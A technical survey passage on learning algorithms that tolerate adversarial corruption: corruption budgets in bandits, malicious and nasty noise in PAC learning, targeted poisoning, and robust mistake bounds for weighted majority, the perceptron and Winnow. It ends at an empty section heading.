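# Online learning and bandit algorithms that tolerate a bounded amount of adversarial corruption

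## What is a corruption budget, and how is a learner judged against it?

In online learning, a program makes decisions while it is still collecting data. In each round, the learner makes a decision and gets feedback on it. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. Classical theory treats the feedback either as random with fixed odds or as chosen entirely by an adversary. Corruption-tolerant algorithms are designed for cases in between, where most of the feedback is random and unaltered, but an adversary may falsify it up to a total amount C, called the corruption budget. Each algorithm has a proven limit on its losses, which grows with C.

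*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) proposed the model that later papers mostly follow, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. An advertising platform that earns money per click must pick an ad for every page view without knowing how likely people are to click on it. It has to balance showing an ad that has earned well against trying others that might earn more. Suppose an advertiser uses a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) to run searches that trigger a competitor's ad, but never clicks on it. The ad's measured click rate falls, and the platform stops showing it. Fake reviews written by competitors can mislead a restaurant recommendation service in the same way.

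Both kinds of fraud happen on a large scale. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews, more than one in ten of those it received in a year (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*). BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of 10 million hijacked televisions, faked 5 billion ad requests a week (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining botnet*). For fake reviews, the corruption budget is close to a literal budget, because some sellers pay for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps with free products or commissions (Osborne, 2026, *Five Stars Only*).

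### The game, round by round

The literature calls the options arms, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and there are K of them. Each arm pays a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean that the learner does not know. A round in the model of Lykouris and colleagues goes like this:

1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm produces its random reward.
3. The adversary looks at these rewards, at the learner's probabilities and at everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces the rewards with others between 0 and 1.
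4. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities and sees that arm's altered reward.

The learner never finds out what the other arms would have paid. This is bandit feedback, and it makes exploration expensive, since the only way to check on an arm is to pull it. Under full information the learner sees every option's result. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, studied that version, in which N experts each suffer a loss in every round. The learner divides its trust among them and afterwards sees the whole list of losses, as the adversary has altered it. (Papers on experts usually speak of losses and papers on bandits of rewards. Only the sign differs.)

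A learner's total reward says little by itself, because all the arms may be poor. The usual yardstick is regret, the shortfall against the best single arm in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r_t(a) - r_t(a_t) \big),$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward of arm a in round t and $a_t$ is the arm that the learner pulled. Put each arm's mean in place of its realized reward and the result is the pseudo-regret. It has a convenient form. Call the difference in mean between the best arm and arm a the gap, Δ(a), and let N(a) be the number of times the learner pulled arm a. Then

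$$\text{Pseudo-regret} = \sum_a \Delta(a)\, N(a),$$

which is a count of wrong pulls, each weighted by how wrong it was.

Without corruption, a learner needs about log T/Δ² pulls to tell an arm with gap Δ from the best one, and each pull adds Δ to its regret. The best achievable regret is therefore about log T/Δ, summed over all the inferior arms. When an adversary chooses all the rewards, there are no fixed gaps, and the best achievable regret is of order √(KT). Random rewards can be equally hard. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, cite gaps of √(K/T) as the standard case in which no algorithm beats √(KT). Regret is much lower with full information. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives the rates as log N/Δ for random losses, which does not grow with T, and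 √(T log N) for adversarial ones.

Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds and K = 10 arms, nine of them worse than the tenth by 0.1. A learner that pulls a bad arm every time has the maximum possible pseudo-regret, 100,000. Since ln T is about 13.8, the logarithmic rate comes to 9 × 13.8/0.1, or about 1,243. The adversarial rate √(KT) is about 3,162. Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large (the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues has a factor of 1,024 in its sampling rule), so 1,243 is useful for comparing bounds but not for predicting regret.

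### What the budget counts

Write $\tilde r_t(a)$ for the reward of arm a after the adversary has altered it. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C is the sum over rounds:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big| \tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a) \big|.$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary uses at most 1 unit of its budget per round. Once it has changed one arm's reward by some amount, it can change the other arms' rewards by up to that amount without using any more of the budget.

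If the adversary in the example has a budget of C = 1,000, it could wipe out all the rewards in 1,000 rounds, 0.1% of the total. Or it could lower the best arm's reward by 0.1 for 10,000 rounds, just enough to make the ten arms look alike. Under either attack the learner can only guess, which adds an average of 0.09 to its regret each round. The concentrated attack therefore causes about 90 units of regret while it lasts, and the spread-out one about 900. The spread-out attack thus causes nearly one unit of regret per unit of budget, before any lasting effect on the learner's later choices. For standard algorithms that later damage can be far larger, because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations.

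Other papers measure the same attack differently. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023), which deals with ad clicks, defines C as the number of rounds the adversary may corrupt. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses the same count, but its adversary may also alter the context, which is the information the learner sees before it chooses. A corrupted round counts as 1 however slight the change, so the thin attack has size 10,000. For clicks, the count equals the sum of each round's largest change, because a click either happens or doesn't and any change is a change of 1. In general the count is at least as large as the sum, so a bound proved for the sum also holds for the count if the adversary alters only rewards. A bound proved for the count can fail badly for the sum, because a tiny change in every round makes the count equal to T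 even when the sum is small.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) counts only changes to the reward of the arm that the learner pulled. If the learner is still pulling all ten arms evenly during the thin attack, it pulls the corrupted arm in about 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds, and the attack has size 100. The same attack therefore has size 1,000, 10,000 or 100, depending on which paper's definition is used.

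Definitions of the budget also differ in smaller ways. Ito's budget, like the one in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), limits changes to expected rewards, so lowering a click probability from 0.6 to 0.5 counts as 0.1. An adversary that changes realized clicks gets the same effect by erasing one click in six. Each erased click counts as 1, which also averages 0.1 per round. The two measures differ when the adversary tampers with several arms independently, because the largest realized change in a round is then, on average, bigger than any single arm's average change. Lykouris and colleagues require the total corruption to stay below C in every possible run, while Gupta and colleagues let C be random, since the adversary reacts to what the learner does, and state their bound in terms of the corruption that actually occurred.

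Published bounds are hard to compare even when they use the same measure of corruption, because they differ in whether the adversary sees the learner's current action, whether the learner knows the corruption budget C, whether regret is computed from clean or corrupted rewards, and whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability.

### Whether the adversary sees the action

In the four steps above, the adversary commits to its corruption before the learner draws an arm. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call such an adversary weak, although it knows the whole past and the learner's probabilities. A strong adversary sees the arm before deciding what to do to its reward. Other papers use different names. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call the weak adversary "medium", and they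 refer to its actions as corruption and the strong adversary's as attacks. Ito calls the weak model "oblivious" and the strong model "targeted".

An adversary can do more damage with the same budget if it sees which arm the learner pulls before it acts. Suppose it wants the best arm to look no better than the rest. A weak adversary has to lower that arm's reward in every round because it cannot tell when the learner will pull it. A strong adversary lowers the reward only when the learner pulls that arm. If the learner pulls ten arms evenly, this happens in one round out of ten, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 100,000 rounds instead of 10,000, and the learner loses about 9,000 in reward instead of 900. A better algorithm cannot avoid this factor of ten. Wang and colleagues proved that with K arms and a budget of C, a strong adversary can force regret of order KC on any algorithm, whereas a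 weak one adds only order C when the learner knows the budget.

A learner's randomness protects it from a weak adversary. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict the next arm and corrupt only that one, so weak and strong adversaries can do the same damage with the same budget. Liu and colleagues used this observation to prove a lower bound for every deterministic algorithm in linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its features.

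Randomness helps less against a strong adversary and can even hurt the learner. Many bandit algorithms compensate for sampling an arm rarely by giving its observed reward more weight. For example, a reward from an arm sampled with probability 0.01 is multiplied by 100. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why only the strong adversary benefits from this weighting. When a weak adversary alters that arm's reward, the change is multiplied by 100 in one round out of a hundred and ignored in the others, so on average it is counted once. A strong adversary can wait until the rare arm is sampled, and then each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100.

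Liu and colleagues also showed that the order of moves and the way of counting corruption are the same question. A strong adversary, which acts after the draw, could instead write a plan beforehand stating what it will do for each arm, then carry out the entry for the arm the learner pulls. It is therefore equivalent to an adversary that commits in advance but has only the change to the pulled arm counted against its budget. A weak adversary also commits in advance, but the largest change in its plan is counted. A bound that counts only changes to the pulled arm therefore holds against strong adversaries, and it covers weak ones too because the pulled arm's change never exceeds the largest change. Lykouris and colleagues write C for the sum of largest changes, whereas Liu and colleagues, and Di and Gu after them, call that sum C∞ and use C for the changes to pulled arms.

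### Which rewards count

The regret formula does not specify whether $r_t$ is the reward before or after corruption. Lykouris and colleagues score the learner on the corrupted rewards, while Gupta and colleagues, who adopted their model, use the uncorrupted mean rewards.

Luckily the two scores cannot be far apart. Fix any arm a as the standard of comparison. In a given round the adversary moves the reward of a by at most that round's corruption, and it moves the reward of the pulled arm by at most the same amount. The difference between the two rewards therefore moves by at most twice the round's corruption, and over all the rounds by at most 2C. As this holds for every arm a, it also holds for the best one:

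$$\big| \text{Regret}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{Regret}_{\text{clean}} \big| \le 2C.$$

The adversary can reach the factor of two by raising arm a from 0.5 to 1 and lowering the pulled arm from 0.5 to 0, which uses 0.5 of its budget and creates a difference of 1 between the two arms. In the running example, the two regrets can differ by at most 2,000.

An extra 2C only changes a constant if a bound already contains a term proportional to C, but it matters for bounds that grow more slowly with C. Ito proved a bound for the expert problem in which corruption enters as √(C log N/Δ), with regret measured on the corrupted losses. Because the square root of a product is at most the average of its factors, adding 2C turns this into a bound of order log N/Δ + C on the clean losses, which Amir and colleagues had already obtained. Their bound does not imply Ito's in return, so Ito's result is the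 stronger of the two, though it seems at first to contradict theirs.

The appropriate measure of regret depends on what the adversary has corrupted. Ito's rule is to count the corrupted losses if the experts' predictions are themselves corrupted, because the learner then incurs those losses, and to count the clean losses if the adversary has distorted only what the learner observes. Gupta and colleagues argue that clean regret suits most cases of click fraud and fake reviews, since a platform wants to serve its real users well, not bots. Bogunovic and colleagues note, however, that the choice may depend on whether a fake ad click is considered beneficial, as it might be by a platform that can bill for it. Lykouris and colleagues give an example without a malicious adversary, in which nearby construction temporarily makes a restaurant less pleasant. Corrupted regret is the natural measure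 there because the diners' experience is actually worse.

For large C, the regret an algorithm can achieve depends on whether it is measured on corrupted or clean rewards. On corrupted rewards, an algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, keeps regret near √(KT) whatever the budget. No algorithm can do this on clean rewards. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives 0, and an adversary that swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2 in each round. The learner then can't tell the arms apart, so it picks the worse one half the time and loses about T/2 in clean reward, while the adversary uses about T/2 of corruption. The learner's regret on corrupted rewards is close to zero, because its losses in the unswapped rounds cancel against its gains in the swapped rounds, where the better arm gives 0.

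A clean-regret guarantee is therefore of little use when a large, fixed share of all feedback is corrupted. If one in ten observations in the running example were fake, the adversary could have a budget of 100,000, enough to hide a gap of 0.1 for all million rounds. Fakes that a platform catches and removes do not count towards C, so the theory is best seen as a second line of defence against the fakes that its filters miss.

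### What the learner is told, and how sure the bound is

An algorithm that knows the corruption budget C can prepare for the worst case from the start. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that an upper limit on C also works, but the resulting bound is looser. An algorithm that is agnostic to C has neither the exact value nor an upper limit, and it does much worse against a strong adversary as a result.

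As to certainty, some theorems limit the average regret over all the randomness in the game, and others limit the regret in all but a small fraction δ of runs. Consider a learner with a pseudo-regret of 250 in 99 runs out of 100 and of 100,000 in the remaining one. Its average is about 1,250, hardly different from the uncorrupted figure of 1,243, and yet one platform in a hundred would be ruined. Lykouris and colleagues insist on high-probability bounds for a related reason. They define pseudo-regret as an average over runs, in which a run where the learner happens to beat the fixed arm offsets one where it does terribly. (Gupta and colleagues use the same word for the weighted count of wrong pulls in a single run, which is never negative.)

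A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ also gives a bound on the average if δ = 1/T, because the bad runs lose at most T each and so add at most 1 to the average. Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker bound, since an average pseudo-regret of B guarantees in general only that the learner loses less than 100B in 99 runs out of 100.

The main bounds in these papers combine the four choices as follows.

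| Work | Adversary | Learner told C? | Rewards that count | Bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | weak | no | corrupted | with high probability |
| Gupta and colleagues | weak | no | clean | with high probability |
| Amir and colleagues (full information) | weak | no | clean | on average |
| Ito (full information) | weak | no | corrupted | on average |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | strong | one version each way | clean | with high probability |
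| Wang and colleagues | strong | versions each way | clean | mostly with high probability |
| Di and Gu | strong | yes | clean | with high probability |

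## How much malicious noise can any learner survive?

The oldest theorems on learning from falsified data concern a simpler task than the bandit game. The learner receives one batch of labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and produces a hypothesis, which is a rule for labelling future inputs. The adversary is limited to a share η of the batch instead of a total corruption of C.

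Leslie Valiant defined success at this task in 1984, in what is now called the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. An unknown distribution D generates the inputs, and an unknown target rule from a known class gives each input its correct label. A hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D. For any target in the class and any D, the learner must reach error below ε in all but a small fraction δ of runs. With clean data and enough examples, a learner can do this for any ε above zero if the class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

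In the malicious noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each example is independently clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary chooses both the input and the label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993), Kearns and Li gave this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target, D and the learner's internal state, and asked how large η can be before learning to error ε becomes impossible. As with clean regret, only performance on uncorrupted inputs counts.

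### Two worlds that look the same

Their proof constructs two situations that no amount of data can tell apart. Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples from separate sources, but the argument is easier to follow with one:

1. Take two rules that agree on an input v and disagree on an input u. Rule A labels u positive and rule B labels it negative.
2. Let D produce u with probability ε and v with probability 1 − ε.
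3. If A is the target, the adversary always submits u with a negative label. If B is the target, it always submits u with a positive label.
4. When A is the target, the learner therefore sees a positive u with probability (1 − η)ε and a negative u with probability η. When B is the target, the two probabilities change places.
5. The two situations coincide when

$$\eta = (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

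Whichever label the learner gives u, it is wrong under one of the two targets, so the learner has error ε under that target. At a higher noise rate, the adversary can submit honest examples on some of its turns to lower the effective rate to exactly this value.

For ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Out of 10,000 examples, the learner would see v about 9,048 times, u with a positive label 476 times and u with a negative label 476 times.

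Random mistakes do much less harm than a malicious adversary, which concentrates all its examples on a rare input. If every label flips independently with probability 40%, u still has its correct label in about 60% of its appearances, so a learner can identify that label by majority vote over a large enough sample. Learners can tolerate such noise at any rate below one half.

The simple strategy of choosing the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest examples nearly reaches the limit. The target disagrees only with the adversary's examples, about ηn out of n, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most ηn. Even if all of these are clean, its error rate on the (1 − η)n clean examples is at most η/(1 − η), which is the same limit solved for ε. The sample must be large enough for the clean examples to represent D, and the required size grows steeply as η approaches the limit. *Randomized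 Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* cites a lower bound of order d/Δ + ε/Δ² examples when η is Δ below the limit. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1,500 examples when Δ is one percentage point and 60,000 when Δ is a tenth of a point.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an infeasible amount of computation. Kearns and Li gave a fallback that works with any efficient learner that needs s clean examples. It runs the learner on many separate small samples, so that at least one probably contains no false example, then keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with a fresh test sample. This tolerates a noise rate of order (ln s)/s, which is often far below ε/(1+ε).

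### Hypotheses that flip coins

The limit above does not hold for hypotheses that answer at random, although Kearns and Li remarked that their results also apply to these. A hypothesis that flips a fair coin on u has error ε/2 under either target. *Randomized Hypotheses* puts the limit for such hypotheses at 2ε/(1+2ε), or about 9.1% for ε = 0.05.

For a long time nobody knew how to get this benefit from a reasonable amount of data. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could halve the error only with a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reduced it to 6/7 of the deterministic error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) solved the problem with an algorithm that needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the optimum. The algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of rules. It repeatedly finds the rule in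 the class that, if it were the target, would give the mixture its highest error, and shifts some weight towards that rule.

Blanc also showed that coin flips matter only if some input is common enough to appear repeatedly. Otherwise, a learner can fix each coin flip in advance and get a deterministic hypothesis with about the same error. The limit of ε/(1+ε) is therefore a worst case over distributions as well as adversaries.

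### When the adversary picks its victims

Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose which examples it replaces. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999; journal version 2002) removes that restriction. Its adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces the examples of its choice. The number it may replace is random, distributed as if each example were open to replacement with probability η.

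They proved that no learner whose hypothesis gives each input a fixed label can guarantee an error below 2η, and that any class of finite VC dimension is learnable to any error above 2η. The factor of two arises because the nasty adversary can remove evidence. Suppose the input u accounts for 500 of 10,000 examples, or 5%. The nasty adversary can relabel 250 of them, so that the learner sees both labels equally often at a noise rate of 2.5%. The malicious adversary has to leave most of the genuine examples of u in place and add an example with the opposite label for each one that remains, which takes a noise rate of 4.8%.

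Blanc worked out how far coin flips help here too. At a noise rate of 5%, the best achievable errors are:

| What the adversary may do | Hypothesis with fixed labels | Hypothesis that flips coins |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random share of examples (malicious) | η/(1−η), 5.3% | half of that, 2.6% |
| Replace examples of its choice (nasty) | 2η, 10% | 1.5η, 7.5% |
| Replace examples of its choice, when the learner knows D | 2η, 10% | η, 5% |
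| Change only labels, on examples of its choice | 2η, 10% | η, 5% |

Knowing D helps because the learner can notice when some inputs appear more often than they would under D. A clean sample of unlabelled inputs serves the same purpose.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that whether nasty noise is harder for efficient algorithms depends on whether D is fixed. A learner that handles malicious noise efficiently for every D can be turned into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate η, with up to about η of extra error. If the learner only has to succeed on one known distribution, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any ratio r, however large, there are classes that an efficient algorithm learns well at some malicious rate η but no efficient algorithm learns to 51% accuracy at a nasty rate of η/r.

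### What assumptions about the data buy

The indistinguishability proof uses an artificial distribution, so learners might tolerate more noise on milder data. Most work on this question concerns halfspaces, rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Shen and Zhang (2021) review the progress in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*. With no assumption on D, Kearns and Li's methods efficiently tolerate a noise rate of order ε divided by the number of features, which is about 0.005% for ε = 0.05 and 1,000 features. Later algorithms raised this to order ε for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal and exponential.

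Smoothness alone cannot raise the tolerable noise rate much further. If the boundary runs through the middle of a bell-shaped cloud of points, tilting it slightly changes the labels only in a thin wedge. The adversary can fill a wedge of weight ε with contradictory examples, just as it did with u.

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026), which follows a 2025 result of Shen's, gives an algorithm that tolerates a constant noise rate, one that doesn't shrink as the target error ε goes to zero. The result assumes that the inputs form at most 64 equally weighted log-concave clusters and that every clean point keeps a minimum distance, or margin, from the boundary. A clean point then has many clean neighbours on its own side, and a rule that misclassifies it must usually misclassify them too. The algorithm gives less weight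 to outlying points that inflate the variance, then fits a boundary to the reweighted data.

But that constant is 2⁻²⁸, or about one example in 268 million. It exceeds ε/(1+ε) only when ε is below roughly four in a billion. Zeng and Shen note that a more careful analysis would raise it to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or 0.05% for two. The margin must also be large. For ε = 0.05, it must be about 32 times the largest standard deviation that the assumptions allow a cluster in any direction. The result proves that the noise limit need not shrink with ε on well-separated data, but it gives no usable protection at ordinary noise rates.

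### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

So far the adversary has tried to raise the average error. In targeted poisoning, it knows which input the learner will label next and corrupts up to a share η of the batch to make that one prediction wrong. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of order dη, and a deterministic learner can attain it.

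If no rule is perfect (the agnostic case), deterministic learners fail almost completely. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict the next one. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. An adversary that knows the next toss and can alter 200 of the recorded tosses (2%) can nearly always make the majority differ from it. A learner that predicts the majority is then wrong almost every time, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time.

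A learner can limit the damage from poisoning by changing its predictions gradually. Suppose the probability that it guesses heads rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the recorded share of heads goes from 40% to 60%. Altering 2% of the record shifts that probability by only 0.1, so the learner is wrong about 60% of the time. But with clean data from a slightly biased coin, it sometimes guesses the less likely side, which raises its error rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Widening the range reduces the damage from poisoning but increases this extra error, and the two balance when the width is of order √η.

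*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that no learner can do substantially better. Any learner that predicts well on clean data must switch from tails to heads as the coin's bias crosses a window of width about √η around one half. Somewhere in that window, shifting the bias by order η must change the learner's probability of guessing heads by order √η, and the adversary picks a coin with that bias. For a class of VC dimension d, the adversary can concentrate its corruption on the fraction 1/d of the data that is relevant to its target. The optimal excess error over the best rule in the class is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

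The adversary gains nothing by seeing the learner's random bits. In the coin example, the learner could draw a threshold between 40% and 60% and announce it. The adversary can change the guess only if the clean record lies within 2 points of the threshold, on the side that suits the adversary, and the probability of this is still 0.1. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any guarantee attainable against an adversary that cannot see the bits is also attainable against one that can. This result does not extend to bandit learners, because an adversary that sees the chosen arm can force K times as much regret.

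### From a rate to a budget

If each falsified example counts as 1, a noise rate of η over T rounds corresponds to a budget of C = ηT, so an error of order η means on the order of C mistakes. In the running example of a million rounds and C = 1,000, η is 0.1%. A hypothesis with error η/(1 − η) would make about 1,001 mistakes on a million clean inputs, and one with the nasty-noise error of 2η would make 2,000. The agnostic rate for targeted poisoning would give about 31,600 excess mistakes even with d = 1, but that model lets the adversary poison the batch afresh for every prediction, which a single budget does not allow.

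The indistinguishability proof also shows that a learner that predicts in every round can be forced to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to C. At the critical noise rate, u appears in about (1 − η)εT clean rounds, which equals ηT, or C. In each of these rounds, the learner's prediction is wrong under one of the two targets, so under at least one of them it makes at least C/2 mistakes on average.

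The upper bounds do not carry over as directly, because malicious noise arrives at a steady average rate, mixed in with clean examples, whereas an adversary with a budget of C can corrupt the first C examples before the learner sees any clean ones.

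## How many extra mistakes do false labels and altered attributes cause online?

The standard theory of online prediction covers such concentrated attacks. In the mistake-bound model from *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), the learner receives an input, predicts its label as 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. There is no separate training stage, and an adversary may choose the inputs and their order. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong predictions over any such sequence, however long.

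The simplest algorithm with a mistake bound is halving. It keeps a list of every rule in a finite class that agrees with all the labels so far, and it predicts with the majority. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and halving deletes them. The true rule always stays on the list, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 10 for N = 1,024.

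One false label breaks this guarantee. Halving deletes the true rule because it disagrees with the false label, and never restores it. If each of the remaining rules errs at some point, the algorithm eventually has no rules left to predict with.

### Losing weight instead of being deleted

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replaced deletion with a gradual loss of influence. Every rule starts with weight 1. The learner predicts the label whose supporters have the larger total weight, and after each round it halves the weight of every rule that was wrong. The mistake bound takes four steps:

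1. The total weight starts at N and never rises.
2. When the learner errs, the rules that were wrong hold at least half of the total weight. They lose half of that, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value.
3. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most N(3/4)^M.
4. A rule that has erred m times still has weight (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total.

Solving for M gives

$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

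If the true rule is one of 1,024 and the adversary falsifies 25 labels, the true rule disagrees with the observed labels 25 times. The learner then makes at most 2.41 × (25 + log₂ 1,024), or about 84, mistakes against the observed labels. Against the true labels, it could make up to 25 more, or 109. With no false labels, the bound is 24, compared with 10 for the halving algorithm, so protecting against false labels raises the bound even when there are none.

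A milder penalty works better when more labels are false. If the learner multiplies the weight of a wrong rule by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the mistake bound for 1,000 false labels falls from about 2,434 to 2,189, but the bound for 25 rises from 84 to 186. Whatever the penalty, the bound grows by at least 2 mistakes per false label, and no other deterministic algorithm can guarantee less in general. If one rule always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, an adversary can make the learner wrong in every round, although one of the two rules is right at least half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth reduced this growth by randomizing. Their learner predicts 1 with a probability equal to the share of weight behind 1, which brings the increase per false label as close to 1 as desired.

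The bound holds for any placement of the false labels, but an early attack can keep causing mistakes long after it ends. Suppose the pool contains only the true rule and its exact opposite, and the adversary reverses the first 1,000 labels. The true rule ends the attack with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ while its opposite still has weight 1, so the learner follows the opposite for about 1,000 more rounds and makes about 2,000 true mistakes in all. A variant by Littlestone and Warmuth prevents this by halving a weight only while it is above a fixed fraction of the average weight. With a fraction of one quarter, their bound allows at most 20 mistakes after the attack ends. However, the guaranteed limit on mistakes per scattered false label rises from 2.41 to about 5.2.

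### Linear rules and the perceptron

Weighted majority must store a weight for every rule, which is impossible for a class as large as all linear classifiers. The perceptron stores a single vector w. For an input x, it predicts the label y (+1 or −1) from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and after a mistake it adds yx to w. If all inputs have length at most R and some unit vector u separates the two labels with margin γ, meaning y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (Vembu and Zilles, 2016) gives this standard bound and the argument behind it.

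A false label usually means that no vector separates the data. The analysis then measures how badly u fails. The hinge loss of an example is 1 − y⟨u, x⟩/γ, or zero if that is negative, and H is the sum over all examples. Each mistake raises ⟨w, u⟩ by at least γ times one minus the example's hinge loss, so after M mistakes ⟨w, u⟩ is at least γ(M − H). Meanwhile the length of w is at most R√M. Combining the two gives γ(M − H) ≤ R√M, and therefore

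$$M \le H + \frac{R}{\gamma}\sqrt{H} + \Big(\frac{R}{\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

False labels raise the mistake bound most when they fall on the inputs that were easiest to classify, which are those farthest from the boundary. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound for clean data is 100. A flipped label on an input at distance 1 from the boundary has a hinge loss of 11, so 25 of them make H = 275 and raise the bound to about 541. If the 25 flipped examples are exactly at the margin, each has a hinge loss of 2 and the bound is about 221.

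The bound also depends on the method of analysis. Vembu and Zilles describe a technique of Freund and Schapire that adds one artificial coordinate per example to make the data separable again. For the same algorithm and the 25 distant flips, this technique gives a bound of 4,225.

The hinge-loss bound also covers altered inputs. Moving an input by a distance a raises its hinge loss by at most a/γ. If an adversary moves inputs by a total distance of 2.5 and keeps each input's length at most R, then H is at most 25 and the bound is 175 mistakes.

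### The closure algorithm

Intersection-closed classes allow a simple strategy, the closure algorithm, which needs neither a margin nor a weight for each rule. In these classes, the overlap of any two rules' positive regions is also the positive region of a rule in the class. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides are an example, if the empty region is included. The algorithm predicts 1 only inside the class's smallest positive region that contains every positive example so far. A single negative example falsely labelled positive can enlarge that region far beyond the true one, and the plain algorithm never shrinks it.

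Auer and Cesa-Bianchi (1998), in *On-line learning with malicious noise and the closure algorithm*, extended the strategy to cope with K false labels and proved a mistake bound of

$$m + (d+1)K,$$

where m is now the mistake bound of the plain algorithm on clean data and d measures the complexity of the class. If d is 4, 25 false labels add up to 125 mistakes. Weighted majority guarantees about 60 extra, and its cost per false label does not grow with the complexity of the class. The advantage of the closure algorithm is computational, since for several classes it runs efficiently. In the 1994 conference version, Auer and Cesa-Bianchi also showed how to turn any algorithm for online label noise into a batch learner that tolerates malicious noise. For several classes, theirs tolerates the highest noise rate that any learner can.

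### When the adversary alters the attributes

Littlestone's 1988 paper also introduced Winnow, an algorithm for inputs with many attributes of which only a few matter. Winnow gives each attribute a weight and predicts 1 if the weights of the attributes present add up to more than a threshold. If it wrongly predicts 0, it multiplies those weights by a constant greater than 1, and if it wrongly predicts 1, it cuts them. When the label is 1 exactly when at least one of k relevant attributes is present, Winnow makes on the order of k log N mistakes with N attributes. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer proved in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* that an adversary can force the perceptron to make on the order of kN mistakes. For k = 3 and N = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 30 mistakes for Winnow and 3,000 for the perceptron.

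*Redundant Noisy Attributes, Attribute Errors, and Linear-Threshold Learning Using Winnow* (Littlestone, 1991) lets an adversary change attribute values arbitrarily. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) reports that the resulting mistake bound depends on the sum of all the changes and requires that a linear rule separate the unaltered data. The budget here counts attributes instead of rounds. If each attribute records whether an email contains a certain word, an adversary that hides 100 words in one email uses 100 units of the budget.

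Such a bound does not help when a little noise affects every input, because the sum of the changes then grows with the number of rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied this case, using random noise with mean zero and a distribution that an adversary may change from round to round. They judged the learner on the unaltered inputs and proved that learning is in general impossible from one noisy copy of each input but possible from a few independent copies. For example, if the learner needs x² but sees only x plus noise, squaring one noisy copy overestimates x² on average by the variance of the noise, which the learner does not know. Multiplying two independent copies gives x² on average.

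### Why attribute noise is harder than label noise

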